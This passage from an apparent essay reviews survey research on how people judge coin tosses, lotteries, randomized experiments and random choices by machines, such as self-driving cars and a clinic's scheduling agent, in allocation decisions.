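In most countries, the most common rating for the lottery was zero. In India, China and Uganda, the gap between the two methods was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

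These ratings don't show that people reject lotteries between equal claims. Some of a thousand nurses will have serious illnesses, and a committee that can identify them has a good reason to put them first. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their description may have made the committee sound better at predicting benefit than real doctors are. A survey would also make a clinic's agent sound more accurate than it is if it described the agent as "choosing the patient who will benefit most" and didn't mention the errors in the agent's scores.

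### Refusing to toss a coin

In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) studied cases where the reasons on each side seem equal. In their main scenario, a car crash injures a woman of 69 and a man of 32, and the hospital has one free intensive care bed. One doctor would save the woman because the man caused the crash. Another would save the man because he has more years to live. A third thinks these arguments are equally strong. Some participants, mostly Dutch students, judged the arguments. Others had to choose between saving the woman, saving the man and tossing a coin.

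The table shows the results for this scenario and three others.

| Decision | Judged the reasons equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the intensive care bed | 59% | 17% |
| Who gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name comes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether to see a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

When lives were at stake, far fewer people chose the coin than judged the reasons equal. For the article and the evening out, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Another version lowered the stakes by giving the hospital two beds, one offering an 80 per cent chance of survival and the other 40 per cent, but people were no more willing to use a coin to decide who got the better one.

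When Keren and Teigen asked a new group which of the three choices was fairest, only 36 per cent picked the coin. The coin did well on fairness only when the alternatives were other random methods, such as having a nurse draw a name. So it would be wrong to conclude that most people thought the toss was fair but wouldn't use it.

The wording also made a large difference. In one experiment, 30 per cent of people would "toss a coin" to decide who got the bed, but 67 per cent would "use a random device" and 78 per cent would "give an equal chance" to both. Some may have thought that an equal chance meant doing their best for both patients, but that can't explain why a random device got more support than a coin, which is itself a random device. Keren and Teigen conclude that people "approve the principle, but hate the practice".

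People can dislike a coin toss even when it doesn't favor one person over another. Keren and Teigen mention an unpublished experiment in which a doctor weighs two treatments for one cancer patient, can't decide, and tosses a coin. Participants strongly disliked this. An AI agent that chooses randomly between two acceptable treatments for a patient could therefore face similar objections. People expect a doctor to have a reason for choosing a treatment, and they may expect the same of a machine that does the doctor's job.

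### Do people object to experiments?

Research on attitudes to experiments comes closest to testing whether people accept a random choice among acceptable actions. In a randomized experiment on two policies, an organization assigns each person one policy at random, although it could have given either policy to everyone. If people accept both policies but object to the experiment, they may also object when an AI agent chooses at random among acceptable actions.

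Meyer and colleagues (2019) reported such objections across 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Some participants rated a plan to put the reminders on posters, others a plan to put them on badges, and others an experiment that would randomly assign patients to doctors with posters or doctors with badges. On average, people rated the experiment less acceptable than either plan.

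Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argue in *Experimentation Aversion* that comparing averages in this way is misleading. Suppose a restaurant serves each guest a dessert with either milk or peanuts, chosen at random. If 30 per cent of guests can't have milk and a different 30 per cent can't have peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30 per cent, but the random choice is unacceptable to 60 per cent. Each of these guests objects to one of the desserts and may have nothing against randomness.

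The same can happen with ratings. Suppose Ana gives one policy 5 points and another 3, while Ben gives them 3 and 5. Both policies average 4. If Ana and Ben each rate an experiment the same as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 3, so it looks less popular than either policy even though neither of them objects to the experiment itself.

To test for this, Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to compare the experiment with each person's less preferred policy, but each original participant had rated only one option. The researchers therefore asked 99 new people to rate both policies in seven of the nine scenarios, and used the correlation between their ratings to pair up the original participants' answers. On this analysis, people disliked the experiments (average rating 3.48) no more than the worse policy in each pair (3.44).

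They had other objections to the remaining two scenarios. In one, only the description of the experiment revealed that the hospital director could have used both posters and badges but gave each doctor just one. In the other, a doctor prescribes one of two blood pressure drugs. The doctor seems unsure which drug to use only in the version with an experiment, where the doctor may also be running an illegal trial. Meyer's team denied that the reanalysis had fixed a problem. In their view, it had combined their data with new data to reach a different conclusion.

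A better test is to have the same people rate both options and the experiment comparing them. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) did this in five preregistered studies with 1,955 people, reported in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*. People often disapproved of an experiment even though they approved of both options in it. The dessert explanation can't account for these objections, because the researchers knew what each person thought of each option. However, this design doesn't remove the other worry, that describing an experiment may reveal a doctor's uncertainty or a neglected alternative.

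In 2023, Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies and ran six altered versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) report in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the exact repetition produced the same aversion but the altered versions did not, and that Mazar and colleagues concluded the effect was "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas and colleagues reply that the altered versions changed too many things at once. For example, participants rated several hospitals on six questions instead of one doctor on one question, and some of the questions did show an aversion. It seems that people object to some experiments on acceptable options, but that how strongly they object depends on the details of the description.

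The dessert example also shows a risk in defining an acceptable set. Suppose the clinic's agent chooses at random between three reminder messages, and surveys show that 90 per cent of patients accept each one. If no patient objects to more than one message, 30 per cent of patients object to something in the set. The clinic would do better to let patients rule out messages they dislike and have the agent choose at random from the rest.

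### How an agent's draw differs from an experiment

People can be more tolerant of an experiment because its purpose is to learn something. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, an interview about roughly 20 studies, Simonsohn imagines giving students safe electric shocks in class. Students would be outraged if there were no reason for the shocks, but might be more understanding if they were part of a controlled experiment. An agent that explores in order to learn could offer a similar justification, but a quantilizer that has finished learning can't, because it keeps choosing at random without anyone learning from the results.

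An experiment also ends, and then everyone can have whichever option worked better, whereas an agent's random draws may continue for as long as the clinic uses the agent. But a patient may dislike being used as a test subject for other people's benefit, and this objection doesn't apply to an agent that draws to protect patients from errors in its own scores.

The two also differ in whether there is enough for everyone. A hospital could give every doctor a poster, but the clinic can't give every patient the same appointment. The studies of experiments are therefore most relevant when an agent chooses between messages or treatments for one person, and the coin-toss studies are more relevant when it chooses between Ana and Ben.

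### Random choice by machines

Most of the few studies of random choice by machines are about car crashes. The most thorough, *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021), covers 935 people in Germany and the United States. In the German part, students earned an average of about €8.70 for a tedious task. Some then had to cancel either one person's earnings or two other people's, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal odds. The decision was hypothetical for one group, while in the other people really lost their money.

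The American participants read scenarios about machines. In one, an empty self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian or two. In the other, an algorithm could send a specialist to only one of two COVID-19 patients, one of whom was younger and the other more likely to survive.

| Decision | People deciding | Chose the random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel one person's earnings or two people's, hypothetical | 52 | 35% |
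| Cancel one person's earnings or two people's, real | 50 | 46% |
| Car kills one pedestrian or two | 389 | 31% |
| Algorithm sends a specialist to one of two patients | 372 | 51% |

Random choice was most popular when neither option was clearly better. But many people chose it even when it did more harm on average. Almost a third of participants preferred an even draw between one death and two, which averages 1.5 deaths, to the certainty of one death. The students randomized more often when the money was real, but with about 50 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

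Bodenschatz and colleagues think the students randomized for moral reasons. They asked another 72 students to judge the three possible decisions about the money, and half rated the random draw as the most moral. This shows that many people approve of randomizing, but not why the original students did it. Some of them may have wanted to avoid the decision. Keren and Teigen describe an earlier study by Beattie and colleagues in which participants imagined deciding which of two sisters would inherit a piano. Sixty-three per cent preferred to have somebody else toss a coin, and 29 per cent wanted to decide themselves.

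The scenario with the specialist was based on Keren and Teigen's kidney scenario, where only 26 per cent chose the coin. The difference between the results doesn't show that people accept random choice more readily from an algorithm than from a doctor, because other things changed too. The new version said "random draw" instead of "coin", and in Keren and Teigen's experiments a similar change of wording more than doubled support. The participants also came from a different country and answered during a pandemic. To find out whether the algorithm made a difference, researchers would have to describe the same draw to everyone and vary only who or what carried it out.

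*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) argues that people want impartiality and don't particularly care about chance. In the study, 102 people were asked whom a self-driving car should hit when it could save only one of two people. They could choose one of the two, or a rule that ignored personal characteristics. The rule was sometimes to pick at random, sometimes to alternate between the two kinds of victim, and sometimes to take no action and hit whoever was in the way. People chose the impartial rule 76 per cent of the time when it meant inaction, 67 per cent when it meant a random choice and 61 per cent when it meant alternating.

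Inaction doesn't give both people an equal chance, since the person in the car's path is certain to die. Its popularity suggests that many participants cared more about keeping age, sex and status out of the decision than about equal chances. This fits Stone's account of lotteries better than Broome's. However, people may have preferred inaction because they didn't want the car to swerve and kill someone. The preference for impartiality also had limits. Participants chose the impartial rule 90 per cent of the time when choosing between a man and a woman, but only 41 per cent when choosing between a child and an elderly person.

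An Australian survey in Rafiee (2025), *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, comes closest to describing a draw from an acceptable set. Participants could choose an "objective decision system" that would list the justified outcomes of a crash and pick one at random. This was the most popular answer in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, the car could injure a motorcyclist instead of killing someone, and most people wanted it to cause the injury. This is some evidence that people accept a draw among justified outcomes, but not when one outcome is clearly less bad. However, the paper doesn't report the number of participants or the percentages, and calling the system "objective" may have made it more attractive.

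Earlier surveys also found support for random choice. In Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014), participants preferred random chance to an informed decision about whom a car should hit. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* (Wintersberger, Frison and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 330 people about machines in morally ambiguous situations. Slightly more preferred decisions based on ethical rules, but they saw randomizing as the most just and morally right method. Grinbaum's proposal that cars draw lots in unavoidable crashes therefore has considerable public support, though not for every kind of crash.

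None of these surveys covers the safety argument or an agent that chooses at random between acceptable ways of doing ordinary work, such as booking appointments. People might react quite differently if they learned that an agent chooses at random because its ratings may be wrong. Some could find this reassuring, while others might ask why the clinic uses the ratings at all.

### Do explanation and experience help?

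Several of Keren and Teigen's experiments show what makes a coin toss more acceptable. In one, 23 per cent of people chose the coin in the usual intensive care scenario. This rose to 48 per cent when the description stressed that neither doctor would change their mind, and to 40 per cent when the third doctor asked whether anyone had a better method. A clinic that wants patients to accept a draw should therefore explain how it first looked for a better reason to choose one patient over another.

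Comparing cases can also make the coin more acceptable. Some participants read about two middle-aged women instead of the older woman and the younger man, and nothing in the description favoured either woman. People who had not seen the other version first rated the coin about 3 out of 10 in both versions. But people who had just read about the older woman and the younger man rated it 5.5 for the two women. After seeing a case with reasons to prefer one patient, they were more likely to notice that this one had none.

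People were also more willing to use a coin when they distrusted the person deciding. In the kidney scenario, the coin's acceptability rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10 when the doctor was a distant relative of one of the patients. The clinic could similarly tell patients that a draw prevents the receptionist from favouring anyone. But even in this experiment, the coin was only about as acceptable as giving the kidney to one of the patients.

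The effects of experience with lotteries are harder to judge. Thomas and colleagues suggest that Americans may be relatively favourable to lotteries because they know them from other contexts, such as immigration. Other differences between countries could explain this just as well. Bodenschatz and colleagues mention reports that patients in Pennsylvania who lost a lottery for the COVID-19 drug remdesivir still supported the lottery, but this evidence is anecdotal.

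Losing a lottery can affect what people do later. Thomas and colleagues describe a study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues about people who missed out on a vaccine at first but later became eligible. They were 22 per cent more likely to refuse it if the first doses had been allocated by lottery than if the researchers didn't specify the method. But refusals were even more common when the first doses had gone to certain priority groups, such as high-risk people in shared housing. People may therefore dislike a lottery in advance but find it easier to lose one than to learn that others were given priority.

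Experience can also turn people against chance. In 1968, Italy beat the Soviet Union in a European Championship football semi-final by a coin toss. According to Keren and Teigen, people disliked this so much that penalty kicks replaced the toss. Keren and Teigen think penalties are also largely a matter of chance, but spectators see them as a test of skill.

### What acceptance can and cannot show

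The football example shows why popularity is a poor test of whether a draw is defensible. The clinic could make its lottery more popular by adding a random number to each patient's score and announcing that the highest score wins. Ben might accept the result more easily because he would think Ana had a stronger claim. But the clinic would have deceived him and taken away his chance to question the draw.

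Attitudes that change with the wording are also weak evidence about morality. A fair coin gives two patients the same chances whether a survey calls it a coin or a random device. If the name alone raises support from 30 to 67 per cent, many of the answers must depend on something other than how the patients are treated. People who approve of a rule for others also haven't agreed to accept its harms themselves. Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, notes that many people want self-driving cars to sacrifice one person to save several, but don't want to buy a car that would certainly sacrifice them. She considers random choice as a possible compromise, since it would give the owner some chance of survival.

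An objection from a minority can still be important. If nurses with weak immune systems object to the vaccine lottery because it ignores their greater risk, they have pointed out a difference in the strength of people's claims that the clinic should consider. If patients object because they suspect staff rigged the draw, the clinic should let them check it. Patients who simply dislike coin flips have a weaker complaint, but the clinic has reason to consider it if they start to avoid treatment.

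When a government or a public hospital introduces the lottery, public acceptance matters for another reason: citizens have some right to decide how their institutions treat them, even if philosophers think they have chosen the second-best method. For example, they could reasonably prefer a committee of doctors to a lottery and accept that the committee will sometimes make mistakes. But a majority can't settle the matter for everyone. If most people in a town wanted the clinic to always book its long-standing patients first, newcomers with equal needs would still have a complaint.
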